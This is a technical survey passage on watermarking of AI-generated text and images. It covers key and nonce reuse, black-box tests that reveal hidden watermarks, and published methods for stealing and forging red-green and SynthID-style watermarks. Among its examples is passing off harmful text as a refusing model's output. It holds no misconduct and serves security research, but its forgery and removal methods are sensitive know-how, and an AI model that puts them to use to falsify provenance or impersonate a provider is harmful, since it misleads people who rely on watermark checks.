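| Dual keys, λ = 0.1 | 0.82 | 92% | 1.2 |
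| Dual keys, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 79% | 1.8 |
| A random key from a pool of ten for each answer | 0.1 | 62% | 5.3 |
| A different key for each answer | 0 | 58% | 10 |

The pool of ten keys nearly doubles the variance of the vote share, so ten answers give only about as much information as five independent ones. The effect looks small in pairs of answers, where agreement rises only from 58% to 62%.

The formula assumes that both answers face the same probabilities at the deciding token and that nothing else links them. In the simulated model, where these assumptions hold, the results were close to the predictions. At a λ of 0.1, dual keys left 82.4% of the extra agreement, and the formula predicted 82%. In real answers, the reasoning may settle the result before the deciding token, as it often does in mathematics, and the formula then overstates the effect.

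### Settings that help only partly

Guo and colleagues tried several simpler ways to separate the answers in vLLM. The table gives the AUROC of the vote share for three of the five formats:

| Setting | TriviaQA, short answer | TriviaQA, JSON | GSM8K, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 83% | 85% | 91% |
| Default watermark | 50% | 50% | 76% |
| "All" mode | 83% | 52% | 85% |
| Random nonce in each prompt | 62% | 69% | 84% |
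| Dual keys, λ = 0.1 | 69% | 78% | 91% |
| Dual keys, λ = 0.5 | 76% | 82% | 91% |

vLLM's "all" mode leaves a token unwatermarked if its context overlaps the prompt or has already appeared there. The first few tokens of each answer are then truly random, which is enough to fix short answers. But 91% of the JSON trivia requests still produced ten identical answers. The likely reason is that a JSON answer starts with fixed punctuation and a field name. Random sampling can't vary tokens that the format dictates, so all ten answers reach their first free choice with the same context.

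Adding a nonce to the prompt doesn't change the keys, because vLLM generates them without using the prompt. The nonce can slightly change the model's probabilities, which probably explains the partial improvement.

A shared phrase is less likely to fill a longer context. In a test with "all" mode and a one-token marker before the answer, the extra agreement was 44% of the maximum with two-token contexts, 28% with four and 9% with eight. When the researchers made the marker long enough to fill the eight-token context, the extra agreement roughly doubled, to between 15% and 19%. A provider can't choose a context long enough for every format its customers might request.

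Another method, GumbelSoft, adds true randomness to the Gumbel-max choice. It worked for most mathematics tests but not for trivia. It also no longer guarantees that each answer, taken alone, follows the model's original probabilities.

### Keeping the answers independent

The three remedies described in the previous section make the answers to one request fully independent, at least if the function that generates the random numbers is an ideal PRF. They are a separate secret key for each answer, a context history shared across the request, and SOLO, which combines a shared history with anchored contexts.

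Keeping the answers independent weakens detection. The table gives the share of watermarked answers that each method detected at a false positive rate of 1%. It includes the fixed key, which doesn't keep the answers independent, only for comparison.

| Model and task | Fixed key | Ten separate keys | Shared history | SOLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 30.6% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 21.9% |
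| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K in JSON | 51.6% | 33.1% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA in JSON | 20.8% | 9.6% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM8K | 64.4% | 48.2% | 48.4% | 54.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B, TriviaQA with reasoning | 35.0% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 28.1% |

All three remedies preserved the value of voting. On TriviaQA, their majority answers scored on average within 0.7 percentage points of the unwatermarked ones. SOLO usually weakened detection the least. Across 26 combinations of model, task and format, it detected significantly more unedited answers than separate keys did in 21 combinations, and significantly more than the shared history did in 20.

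SOLO's advantage is less certain when someone edits the text. With 10% of the tokens randomly replaced, SOLO still beat separate keys in 16 combinations and lost in one. But against whichever alternative had done best on the unedited text, it was significantly ahead in only one combination and behind in two. That one lead was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The comparison may also favour SOLO, because the separate keys were tested with ordinary four-token contexts. When Guo and colleagues used SOLO's contexts with a fixed key and no shared history, they detected 55.7% of the JSON mathematics answers, compared with 51.6% for four-token contexts. Some of SOLO's lead seems to come from its contexts. Separate keys with SOLO's contexts might do nearly as well, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

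SOLO is faster to check than a pool of keys. For an answer of 250 tokens, its detector took 2.17 milliseconds on one processor thread, compared with 1.45 for a fixed key and 14.64 for ten separate keys. Generation took 3.5% longer than without a watermark, about the same as with separate keys. SOLO's detection also improves when a request has fewer answers. With four instead of ten, it detected 44.8% of the JSON mathematics answers. A provider that knew it needed only four answers could also use a smaller pool of separate keys, which would improve detection with those keys too.

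Shared phrases can also push the false positive rate away from its target. Unwatermarked answers that use the same template contain the same contexts, so a secret key that happens to favour the template's wording raises all their scores together. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, thresholds meant to flag 1% of unmarked answers flagged between 0.28% and 6.68%, depending on the watermark, format and key. Counting each phrase only once per text doesn't solve this, because the phrase recurs across texts.

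To compare the methods fairly, Guo and colleagues set each threshold using unmarked answers from the same model and task. A provider checking a text of unknown origin may not be able to do this, so it may struggle to match the table's detection rates while keeping its actual false positive rate at 1%.

The experiments used models with up to 14 billion parameters and only three secret keys per test. The researchers also used some of the GSM8K results to confirm SOLO's design, which could slightly inflate its scores on those problems. Their test code isn't suitable for real use, because an attacker could find its 32-bit secret key by exhaustive search from one watermarked answer. They recommend a cryptographic PRF with a key of at least 128 bits. vLLM's watermark uses Philox, which doesn't meet that standard.

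### Ten requests for one answer

Like SOLO's record, the shared history covers only one request. vLLM returns one answer per request by default, so an application might send the same request ten times to get ten answers, and the history wouldn't carry over between them. Separate keys wouldn't help either if the software numbered them from the start of each request, as it did in the experiments, because every answer would get the first key. A key drawn at random for each answer would still give partial protection.

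An application can also turn off the watermark for a particular request. This suits a program that counts the votes and discards the text, but any answers it publishes will carry no watermark.

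## What outsiders can learn about a watermark by querying the model

Anyone who can query a watermarked model can look for signs of repeated keys. With enough answers, an outsider who doesn't have the secret key can find out that the provider uses a watermark, estimate some of its settings and sometimes write text that the provider's detector accepts as the model's output.

### Counting repeated answers

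A watermark that uses a fixed list of keys is the easiest to notice. Each answer starts at a random point in the list, and if the prompt and settings stay the same, that point determines the whole answer. A list of n keys therefore allows at most n different answers to one prompt.

With 256 keys, an outsider who keeps sending the same prompt has a better than even chance of seeing a repeated answer within 20 queries. By the formula for distinct values given earlier, 1,000 queries should produce about 251 different answers. If the prompt asks for the start of a story, an unwatermarked model should produce close to 1,000.

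Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) based a statistical test on this difference in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*. They collected 1,000 answers of 50 tokens each to the prompt "This is the story of" and checked whether the number of distinct answers grew linearly, as it should for an unwatermarked model. They tried lists of 256 and 2,048 keys on seven open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

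The test detected both lists in every run, even at the 1% significance level. The researchers sent fewer queries than the longer list had keys, but the formula still predicts only about 791 distinct answers, so more than 200 would be repeats.

At the 5% level, the only unwatermarked model the test flagged was Qwen2-7B, in 10% of runs at a temperature of 1. The test also misidentified a different kind of watermark as a fixed list in 30% of runs on Yi-1.5-9B.

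Some of the reported p-values are below 10^−100, which exaggerates the certainty because the test treats the points on the cumulative count as independent, although each one includes all the answers before it. The conclusion doesn't depend on these p-values, because two identical 50-token story openings are already strong evidence if the model normally varies its answers.

Gloaguen and colleagues checked whether models vary that much and found that the number of accidental repeats fell exponentially as answers got longer. Slightly more than 200 tokens were enough to eliminate them, even at a temperature of 0.4. A tester can therefore reduce accidental repeats from a repetitive model by asking for longer answers.

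An outsider can also estimate the length of the key list from the same data. Across five models, the estimates ranged from 256 to 259 for the 256-key list and from 1,831 to 2,107 for the 2,048-key list, with a largest error of about 11%. The stated margins of error for the longer list, between 10 and 14 keys, are too narrow, because none of the five ranges includes the true length.

A provider could use a longer list, but the list would need about 720,000 keys to give an even chance of no repeat in 1,000 queries. The detector would then have to try that many starting points for every text it checks.

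Skipping the watermark on some tokens is an easier way to hide the list. When the researchers skipped a random 5% of tokens, the test no longer detected the 2,048-key list, though it still detected the shorter one. Only about 8% of 50-token answers would contain no skipped token, so most answers that share a starting point would differ somewhere. More queries would partly make up for this. Turning the watermark off for every second query did not hide either list.

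### Tests for red-green lists and context histories

A red-green watermark makes the model's preferences depend on the last few tokens in an unusual way, though it doesn't limit the number of possible answers. Gloaguen and colleagues asked models to finish a sentence with a random fruit from a short list. They varied the start of the sentence and the characters just before the choice.

The green list depends on the last few characters, not on the start of the sentence. A model without a watermark may prefer one fruit to another, but changing a few meaningless characters should not sharply change that preference. If it does, and the preference shifts in the same direction however the sentence starts, a watermark is the most likely explanation.

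This test needs more data than counting repeats does. The researchers used ten sentence openings, nine endings and 100 answers for each combination, or 9,000 answers. They estimated that this would cost less than $3 at OpenAI's late-2024 prices.

The experiments covered eight red-green settings on each of the seven models. In 54 of the 56 combinations, the median result was significant at the 5% level. Both failures were on Qwen2-7B, so the paper's claim that the tests are reliable across models is slightly too strong. Its tables of detection rates also contradict each other for Yi-1.5-9B, where some rates are higher at the 1% level than at the 5% level. This is impossible, so the median results are a safer guide than the detection rates.

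The same test can expose a distortion-free watermark that makes its keys from recent tokens. Such a watermark preserves the model's output distribution only on average over keys, and with a fixed secret key, each context always produces the same key. In tests on the open model Gemma-7B, SynthID-Text was clearly detectable in the median result over 100 runs. The tester had to match the watermark's context length exactly, but an outsider can estimate that length too. For simple red-green list watermarks, the estimate took another 5,000 queries.

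A context history gives outsiders a different clue. The software skips the watermark when a context is already in the history, so the odds of an answer can change when the context is repeated. Suppose a model without a watermark is equally likely to answer "apples" or "pears", but the watermark key for a particular context always selects "apples". The model then always answers "apples" while the context is new, but answers "pears" half the time once the context is in the history.

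Gloaguen and colleagues compared 75 answers from each situation. In every run on all seven models, their test at the 5% level detected a watermark that always picks the same token for a given key. For watermarks that only shift the probabilities, the detection rate ranged from 56% to 100%, depending on the model and setting. The false alarm rate on unwatermarked models was between 1% and 10%.

This comparison works only if the history covers several requests and the provider occasionally clears it. SynthID-Text's usual setting discards the history after each response, which leaves nothing to compare. But the same context then gets the same key in every request, which the fruit test can detect. When the researchers removed the history from the watermarks in this experiment, the fruit test detected all of them on the three models tested.

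In 2024, the researchers also ran all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark. A later check of Gemini 1.5 Flash through Google's developer service also found none, consistent with Google's statement that it watermarked only text from the Gemini app and website. The Claude result is out of date because Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026.

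### Hiding the watermark in unpredictable text

The fruit test is easy because the tester can choose the context and repeat it. A provider can prevent this by adding the watermark only after text that nobody could have predicted, an idea from the scheme by Christ and colleagues mentioned earlier.

Suppose the software watermarks a token only if the model gave the preceding context a probability of at most 2^−40. By the birthday rule, an outsider would need more than a million answers for an even chance of seeing the same context twice at a given position in the text. Asking the model to repeat a set phrase wouldn't help, because the phrase is then predictable and the watermark stays off.

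The drawback is that unpredictable contexts are long. In the earlier example with "water", "wine" and "milk", each token carries about 1.5 bits, so a context would need about 27 tokens to reach 40 bits. Changing any one of those tokens would give the detector the wrong key.

Gloaguen and colleagues tried a simple version with Gumbel-max sampling. Raising the unpredictability threshold weakened the provider's detector, but it weakened the outsider's test faster. This suggests that an intermediate threshold is useful, although they did not measure how well the watermark survives edits.

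### How frequencies reveal the hidden rule

To imitate a watermark, an outsider has to learn which tokens it favours, not just that it exists. A provider that reuses one secret key gradually reveals those tokens. The same context always favours the same tokens, so they appear in the model's answers more often than they would without the watermark.

In the glass example, a watermark with δ = 2 that puts only "milk" on the green list raises the probability of "milk" from 20% to 65%. In 100 examples, an outsider would expect about 20 cases of "milk" without a watermark, give or take four, but would find about 65. They can conclude that the watermark favours "milk" in this context. By repeating the comparison for other contexts, they can gradually build an approximate copy of the rule. Researchers call this watermark stealing.

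An outsider can learn which tokens a watermark favours after a given context by observing the model's output each time that context recurs, and a stronger secret key doesn't prevent this. A good pseudorandom function (PRF) only stops them from working out the favoured tokens for contexts they have never seen, however many others they have studied. The leak therefore depends on how often contexts repeat, and common phrases repeat very often.

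Some watermarks have far fewer contexts to learn than others. Unigram, a red-green watermark that ignores the preceding text, uses a single green list. If the list depends on one preceding token and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 lists. With three preceding tokens, there could be more than 10^14.

An outsider with 24 million tokens of watermarked text would have an average of 480 examples of each one-token context. Most three-token contexts would never appear, but the most common ones would appear many times.

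### Forging a watermark with 30,000 answers

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, the first thorough study of watermark stealing, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) attacked several red-green watermarks on Llama models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They showed that 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens are enough to forge watermarked text. Collecting these answers would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and the attacker can then forge any number of texts without querying the model again.

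The researchers assumed that the attacker knows how the watermark works and all its settings except the secret key. Security research usually assumes this because designs tend to become public. The attacker also has an open model, which they use to write the forged text and to learn what ordinary text looks like. In the main tests, the attacker could not use the provider's detector or see any unwatermarked answers from the target model.

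The main target was SelfHash, a version of the red-green list that researchers had considered safe from forgery. With Mistral-7B as the attacker's model, an average of 82% of the forged texts both passed a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 and received a quality score of at least 6.5 out of 10 from GPT-4. With other open models, the success rate ranged from 55% to 95%. Collecting about 10,000 answers from the watermarked model gave nearly the same results as collecting 30,000.

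A stricter detector helped only a little. At a false positive rate of one in a million, between 64% and 79% of the texts written with Mistral-7B still succeeded.

SelfHash was vulnerable partly because it depends on less text than it seems to. The software hashes the last three tokens and the candidate for the next one, but the candidate's colour depends only on the secret key, the candidate itself and whichever of the four tokens has the smallest hash. About a quarter of the time, the candidate has the smallest hash, so its colour doesn't depend on the earlier text. An attacker can therefore learn a lot from incomplete contexts. When the researchers ignored these, the success rate fell from about 80% to below 50%.

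Forgery can make a provider look responsible for text that its model would refuse to write. One Llama model refused every request in a set of harmful prompts, while Mistral-7B refused only 4%. The researchers learned to imitate the Llama model's watermark from its harmless answers, then used Mistral-7B to answer the harmful prompts with a convincing Llama watermark. This succeeded 87% of the time, about the same as for ordinary writing tasks. They also added the watermark to existing texts by paraphrasing them, which succeeded at least 74% of the time.

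If a watermark carries a customer's identity, a forger could incriminate that person too. The same knowledge also makes a watermark easier to remove.

### What newer attacks need

Results from 2026 show that success in stealing a watermark depends heavily on the watermark's strength and the attacker's access to the model. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares what five methods of stealing red-green list watermarks require. Jovanović and colleagues' 2024 method needs only saved answers. DE-MARK, also from 2024, requires the attacker to query the target model during the attack and see the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens.

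Only these two methods can also forge text. Li and colleagues tested them on Llama 3.1 8B with four red-green settings and 100 forged texts for each. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the DE-MARK texts, but only 47% to 64% both passed the detector and scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality. The detector accepted no more than 1% of the texts forged with the saved-answer method.

That does not contradict the earlier result of over 80%, because Jovanović and colleagues used a stronger watermark (δ = 4) than Li and colleagues (δ = 2). In the glass example, a green "milk" has a probability of 93% at δ = 4 but only 65% at δ = 2, so the stronger watermark is much easier to learn. The target models and software details also differed.

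In the same forgery tests, the detector recognised only 56% to 80% of the genuine texts carrying the weaker watermark. A small δ therefore makes the watermark harder to steal, but the provider misses more of its own text.

DE-MARK worked equally well whether the green list depended on one preceding token or three. It used about 20,000 token queries for each set of 100 texts, or about 200 per text. The longer context probably didn't protect the watermark because an attacker who can query the model with the exact context they need doesn't have to wait for it to appear in a collection of texts.

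A provider can make this attack harder by hiding the token probabilities. An attacker could still estimate them by asking the same question many times, but that would take far more queries.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, instead tried to learn more from saved answers. Their attacker has only 10,000 watermarked texts and can't use the detector. The attacker also doesn't know the watermark's settings, so can't tell which of the preceding tokens affect the key. The 2024 method combines several guesses in fixed proportions, while the new one considers every combination of preceding positions (eight for three tokens) and chooses the most promising one for each new token.

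On red-green lists, this adaptive method got between 36% and 48% of forged texts past a detector with a false positive rate of 1%. The 2024 method managed only 6% to 19% with the same 10,000 texts. The table compares the forgery results for red-green lists:

| What the attacker has | Test | Detector's false positive rate | Forged texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 saved answers | 2024 method, δ = 4 | 0.1% | 80–86%, counting only good-quality text |
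| 30,000 saved answers | 2024 method, δ = 2 | About 1% | 0–1% |
| 10,000 saved answers | 2024 method, settings unknown | 1% | 6–19% |
| 10,000 saved answers | Adaptive method, settings unknown | 1% | 36–48% |
| Live queries and token probabilities | DE-MARK, δ = 2 | About 1% | 98–100%, of which about half to two-thirds were good enough to use |

The rows come from different models and prompts, so only the third and fourth are directly comparable. Those two rows show an improvement in how much an attacker can learn from the same texts.

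The adaptive forgeries still scored much lower than genuine watermarked text, averaging about 2.7 on the detector compared with 8 to 9. If these scores are on the usual z scale, most forgeries would fall below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used. A provider worried about forgery could therefore set a strict threshold, but the detector would then miss more genuine watermarked text that is short or edited.

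SynthID-Text was harder to forge than the red-green list. In a test with a small model, OPT-2.7B, the adaptive forgeries of SynthID-Text scored an average of 0.505, compared with about 0.5 for unmarked text and 0.584 for genuine watermarked text. They therefore covered about 6% of the gap, while the adaptive forgeries of the red-green list covered about 30% on the same model and prompts.

This fits a suggestion by Jovanović and colleagues that distortion-free watermarks might be harder to steal, because the attack relies on changes in token frequencies. But they warned that such watermarks leave these frequencies unchanged only when averaged over many keys. Zhang and colleagues found that their method could learn enough about SynthID-Text to help remove it, so a fixed key leaks some information.

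### The cost of a longer context

Longer contexts slow down an attacker, who sees each one less often, but as explained earlier they also make the watermark easier to damage. If someone changes a fraction e of the tokens at random and each key depends on the last h tokens, the detector can still score a token correctly with probability

(1 − e)^(h + 1),

because the token and its whole context must survive. If 30% of the tokens change, that is 49% for a one-token context and 24% for a three-token context. The detector then needs about four times as much text with the longer context to be equally confident.

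The tests by Jovanović and colleagues show both sides of this trade-off. Each range in the table covers two Llama models and two sets of prompts. In the last column, the researchers paraphrased long watermarked texts, usually of more than 1,000 tokens, with an ordinary tool that had no knowledge of the watermark:

| What determines the green list | Forged texts accepted | Paraphrased texts in which the detector missed the watermark |
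|---|---|---|
| Only the secret key (Unigram) | 79–85% | 1–11% |
| The previous token | 82–96% | 26–38% |
| The candidate and the smallest of four hashes (SelfHash) | 81–87% | 0–3% |
| The sum of the last three tokens' hashes | 54–77% | 71–92% |

The last design is the only one that uses its whole three-token context every time. It reduced forgery, but at least half of the forgeries still succeeded, and most paraphrased texts lost the watermark. Its advantage against forgery may be smaller than the table shows, because the researchers tailored parts of their attack to SelfHash.

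The SelfHash watermark survived paraphrasing best because it usually depends on only two tokens, and their order and exact positions matter less. This also makes it easier to forge, because an attacker gets many chances to learn the same rule.

### Rotating the secret key

As another defence, the provider can pick one of k secret keys at random for each answer. A token that one key favours may be red under the others, so the differences in the combined token frequencies shrink by a factor of about √k. An attacker who can't tell which answers used which key therefore needs roughly k times as many examples to see the differences equally clearly.

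Jovanović and colleagues tried this with SelfHash, using the same 30,000 answers in total. With three keys, the attack still succeeded 81% of the time on writing tasks and 78% on harmful prompts. With four keys, it succeeded 68% and 73% of the time. The modest drop is unsurprising because four keys leave 7,500 answers for each, close to the 10,000 that were almost enough with one key.

Rotation doesn't hide the watermark's existence either. Gloaguen and colleagues still detected red-green lists with three rotating keys on all three models they tried.

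By the same reasoning, it would take about 300 keys to make 30,000 answers as uninformative as 100 answers under a single key. The detector would then have to try all 300, which would make short watermarked texts harder to detect, as described earlier. The researchers didn't test anywhere near that many keys.

Using many keys can make a watermark easier to remove, because an outsider who asks the same question repeatedly can average over the keys and recover the model's ordinary preferences. Jovanović and colleagues cite research that found this problem except when the number of keys was small.

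Changing the key at every token is worse for the detector. It doesn't know which key the software used for a given token, so it has to count the token as green if any key's list contains it. With k keys and a fraction γ of the vocabulary on each green list, an unmarked token counts as green with probability

1 − (1 − γ)^k.

If γ is 25%, the share of unmarked tokens that count as green rises from 25% with one key to 44% with two and 68% with four. As this share rises, watermarked text can exceed it by less, which makes the watermark harder to detect.

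### Keeping the detector private

Access to the detector helps a forger even if the detector outputs only yes or no. When Jovanović and colleagues let the attacker write five versions of each text and check them with the detector, the attacker found an acceptable one between 98% and 100% of the time. One would expect this if each version had about an 80% chance of success. Limiting the number of checks would make forgery harder, but would also inconvenience teachers, journalists and others with honest reasons to check many texts.

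Publishing the exact score would be even riskier. Someone could replace one word at a time and see whether the number of green tokens went up or down, which would reveal the hidden lists directly.

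## Nonce reuse in image watermarks

Text watermarks repeat their keys because the detector has to rebuild them from the words. An image generator can draw a new random value, or nonce, for every picture, but the detector must then find out which one it used. Gaussian Shading, described earlier, hides a user identifier in the starting noise. If it uses a fresh nonce for every image, outsiders can't detect the watermark, but the provider has to try every nonce it has ever used to check an image. Reusing a nonce makes checking quick, but two images can then be enough to reveal the watermark.

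### From an identifier to a picture

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, hide 256 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from Stable Diffusion. The starting noise for such a picture is an array of 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384, numbers, which leaves room for 64 copies of each bit. The software works as follows:

1. It copies the user's identifier 64 times to fill the array.
2. It encrypts the copies with ChaCha20, a stream cipher. ChaCha20 expands a 256-bit secret key and a 96-bit nonce into a long string of bits called a keystream. The software then flips each bit of the copies where the keystream has a 1, an operation called exclusive-or (XOR).
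3. It uses each encrypted bit to set the sign of one number in the noise, negative for 0 and positive for 1.
4. It draws the size of each number at random, and the model turns the noise into a picture as usual.

For an encrypted bit b, the third and fourth steps amount to

z = Φ⁻¹((u + b)/2),

where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as before. If u is 0.5, z is −0.67 when b is 0 and 0.67 when b is 1. As long as the encrypted bits look like coin tosses, the numbers follow the same normal distribution as ordinary noise.

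To read the identifier, the provider inverts the picture, reverses these steps, and takes a majority vote over the 64 copies of each bit. If inversion gets 30% of the signs wrong at random, the vote still gives the wrong value for fewer than one bit in 1,000.

### Two pictures with the same nonce

ChaCha20 is deterministic, so the same key and nonce always give the same keystream. Suppose the identifier is 1011 and the noise has only eight numbers, enough for two copies:

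| | First image | Second image, same nonce | Second image, new nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied identifier | 1011 1011 | 1011 1011 | 1011 1011 |
| Keystream | 0110 0101 | 0110 0101 | 1100 1001 |
| Encrypted bits | 1101 1110 | 1101 1110 | 0111 0010 |
| Signs | + + − + + + + − | + + − + + + + − | − + + + − − + − |

When two images share a nonce, all eight signs in their noise arrays match. The magnitudes still differ, so the images are not identical, but two noise arrays with the same signs have a correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64. With a new nonce, only four of the eight signs match, as one would expect for two unrelated images.

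An outsider can check for this without the key by inverting two pictures and counting the signs that agree. At full size, unrelated pictures should agree at about 8,192 of the 16,384 positions, with a standard deviation of 64. Two pictures with the same sign pattern agree wherever both estimates are right or both are wrong. If inversion gets 20% of the signs wrong in each picture, that happens at 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of positions, which is 46 standard deviations above chance. If it gets 40% wrong, the match is still five standard deviations above chance. This calculation treats the errors as independent. Pictures of similar subjects may share some errors, so a careful outsider would also compare pairs of unwatermarked pictures.

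Reusing a nonce for different users leaks the XOR of their identifiers. If a second user's identifier is 0110, the first keystream encrypts its two copies as 0000 0011. XORing this with the first user's encrypted bits cancels the keystream and leaves 1101 1101, which is the XOR of the two identifiers, repeated. Random bits are unlikely to repeat like that, so the pattern is evidence of reuse. Anyone who knew one identifier could then work out the other.

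### A proof that covers more than one image

Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that no efficient program can distinguish a watermarked picture from an ordinary one. Sampling the noise, denoising it and decoding the picture are all fast, so a program that could tell the two apart could also be used to distinguish ChaCha20's output from random bits, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

Thietke and colleagues pointed out in March 2025 that this proof covers an outsider who sees only one picture, whereas real customers make many. They replaced it with a proof based on a standard security game called IND$-CPA:

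1. The game picks a secret key.
2. The outsider requests up to q watermarked images and chooses the identifier and nonce for each.
3. The outsider chooses one more identifier and nonce. The game tosses a coin and returns either an image with that watermark or an image made from random noise.
4. The outsider guesses which it is.

Blind guessing wins half the time. The watermark is secure if no efficient outsider can do noticeably better.

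Suppose the outsider never uses a nonce twice. If the last image came from random noise, it holds no clue, and the outsider is right half the time. If it carries the watermark, the outsider can beat a coin toss only by recognising ChaCha20's output without the key. Writing ε for the tiny advantage that each image might give, the probability of winning is

½ × (½ + (q + 1)ε) + ½ × ½ = ½ + (q + 1)ε/2.

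For any realistic number of images, this is still practically one half.

The outsider can easily win the game if they may repeat a nonce. They request the same identifier and nonce in the second and third steps, invert both images and compare the signs. In the eight-bit example with perfect inversion, they always recognise a watermarked image. They are wrong only when random noise happens to have the same eight signs, a 1 in 256 chance. They therefore win with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 255/256, or 99.8%, and almost always win with 16,384 signs.

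Real customers can't choose the nonce, so the game gives the outsider more power than they would normally have. But if the provider reuses nonces, a customer only needs to generate two pictures for the attack. Keeping the image model secret may not help, because the outsider could do the inversion with a different model, as Thietke and colleagues note.

### What reuse does to the pictures

The provider can keep or change the key and the nonce separately, which gives four configurations:

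| Key | Nonce | Hidden across many images? | What the provider stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | New for each image | Yes | One key and every nonce |
| New for each image | New for each image | Yes | Every key and every nonce |
| New for each image | Same | Yes | Every key and one nonce |
| Same | Same | No | One key and one nonce |

Thietke and colleagues recommend the first. In their analysis, the second and third are just as secure, because changing either input changes the whole keystream, but keys take more space than nonces.

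They tested the first and last configurations on Stable Diffusion 2.1. To measure variety, they generated 100 images from 10 prompts and compared pairs with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference. To measure quality, they generated 5,000 images from photo captions and calculated FID, which compares the images' overall statistics with those of real photographs, and the CLIP score, which measures how well each image fits its prompt.

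| | No watermark | Fresh nonces | Reused nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (higher means more varied) | 0.630 | 0.627 | 0.547 |
| FID (lower is better) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 69.0 |
| CLIP score (higher is better) | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.331 |

Fresh nonces made no meaningful difference to any score. Reusing the nonce reduced variety by 13%, and the published examples have similar layouts, as one would expect from noise with the same signs. FID also got slightly worse. The CLIP score didn't change, because each picture still matched its prompt. As with text watermarks, someone judging the outputs one at a time could miss the problem.

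### Why providers are tempted to reuse nonces

In ordinary encrypted messaging, the sender attaches the nonce to the message unencrypted. An image has no reliable place for a nonce. Metadata disappears when someone takes a screenshot, and a nonce written into the noise would have to survive compression and editing. Repeating its bits would protect it but would also create a visible pattern in the noise. The provider therefore has to store its nonces and search them.

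Storing the nonces is a smaller problem than trying them all on each picture. A billion 96-bit nonces take up 12 gigabytes, and since nonces need only be unique, the provider could number its images and store only the latest number. It would still have to try every number. Each attempt needs 2,048 bytes of keystream, so a billion attempts need about 2 terabytes. At one gigabyte a second, a single processor core would take 34 minutes to check one picture. The provider could use many cores or, if it had some idea of where the picture came from, try only the nonces from a particular week or a suspected user.

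A longer search also produces more false matches, as calculated earlier, but with 256-bit identifiers the provider can use a stricter threshold. Lowering the false positive rate per nonce from one in a million to one in a trillion raises the share of bits that must match from about 65% to about 72%.

### A small pool of nonces

A provider might compromise by drawing each nonce at random from a fixed pool. By the birthday bound, a pool of 1,000 makes a repeat likelier than not after 38 images. The last column of the table uses the same assumed speed of one gigabyte a second:

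| Nonces in the pool | Images for a better than even chance of a repeat | Time to check one picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38 | 2 milliseconds |
| 1 million | 1,178 | 2 seconds |
| 1 billion | About 37,000 | 34 minutes |

One customer could make 38 images in an afternoon. Among 100 images, about five of the 4,950 pairs would share a nonce. An outsider can compare all the pairs quickly because they invert each image only once.

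A pool of nonces cannot both shorten the search and prevent reuse. It shortens the search only if it holds fewer nonces than images the provider has made, and then some nonces must repeat. With a larger pool, the provider might as well use a fresh nonce for every image and search only the ones it has used.

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, October 2026) claims that practical deployments of Gaussian Shading often use a restricted pool of nonces, or a single nonce for a whole session, to avoid the search. It concludes that such deployments hide the watermark only from someone who sees a single image. This conclusion follows from the argument above, but the paper names no deployment and gives no measurements, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

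### Carrying the seed inside the picture

*Gaussian Shading++* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search for the nonce by embedding a random 32-bit seed in the image. The first half of the noise carries the seed, protected by a pseudorandom code, which corrects errors but looks random to anyone without its key. The second half carries the encrypted message, with 32 copies of each bit instead of 64. The software hashes the seed with a secret key and feeds the result to a PRNG to make the keystream. The detector reads the seed first, then rebuilds the keystream and decrypts the message, so the provider doesn't have to store any nonces.

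If the detector misreads the seed, it can't read the rest of the watermark. At a false positive rate of one in a million, it recognised 97.4% of pictures after JPEG compression and 91.8% with random noise added to the pixels. The original method scored 100% in both tests, but it used a fixed keystream, which required no search.

The seed is also short. The security proof in the 2025 paper assumes that the seed's length grows with the required level of security, but the main experiments used 32 bits. By the birthday bound, a service would probably repeat a seed within about 77,000 pictures, and a million pictures would contain about 116 matching pairs. The first half of the noise depends on the seed and not on the user, so these pairs could come from different customers. The code adds random errors each time, but two encodings of the same seed should still agree far more often than chance.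 A longer seed would solve this, though it might be harder to recover from a damaged picture. Guessing the seed doesn't reveal the keystream, because the secret key also goes into the hash.

### Which configuration the tests used

Some reported weaknesses in Gaussian Shading come from reusing the nonce. The 2024 paper did not explain how to manage nonces, and later researchers handled them in different ways.

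According to Thietke and colleagues, the code released with the original Gaussian Shading paper draws a new key and a new nonce for every image. ISP RAS's *Source code for wibench.algorithms.gaussian_shading.wrapper*, a benchmark program based on that code, does the same. But the developers of a rival watermark based on pseudorandom codes compared it with a version of Gaussian Shading that used a fixed key and nonce. Any loss of variety in that comparison is therefore weak evidence about the method with fresh nonces.

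Yang and colleagues also fixed the keystream when they tested their earlier method in 2025, arguing that managing a separate key for each image is difficult in practice. They generated 80,000 noise arrays with the same message and applied five tests for a normal distribution. The method failed all five. In the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the largest gap between the observed and expected distributions was 0.5, exactly what a position that always has the same sign would produce. Fresh nonces would vary the sign and remove that gap.

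The same paper lists Gaussian Shading among the methods that significantly affect image quality, but its figures don't support this. The t-values, which measure a difference relative to random variation, were 1.0 for FID and 1.5 for the CLIP score. With ten groups of images on each side, a significant difference usually requires a t-value of at least about 2.1.

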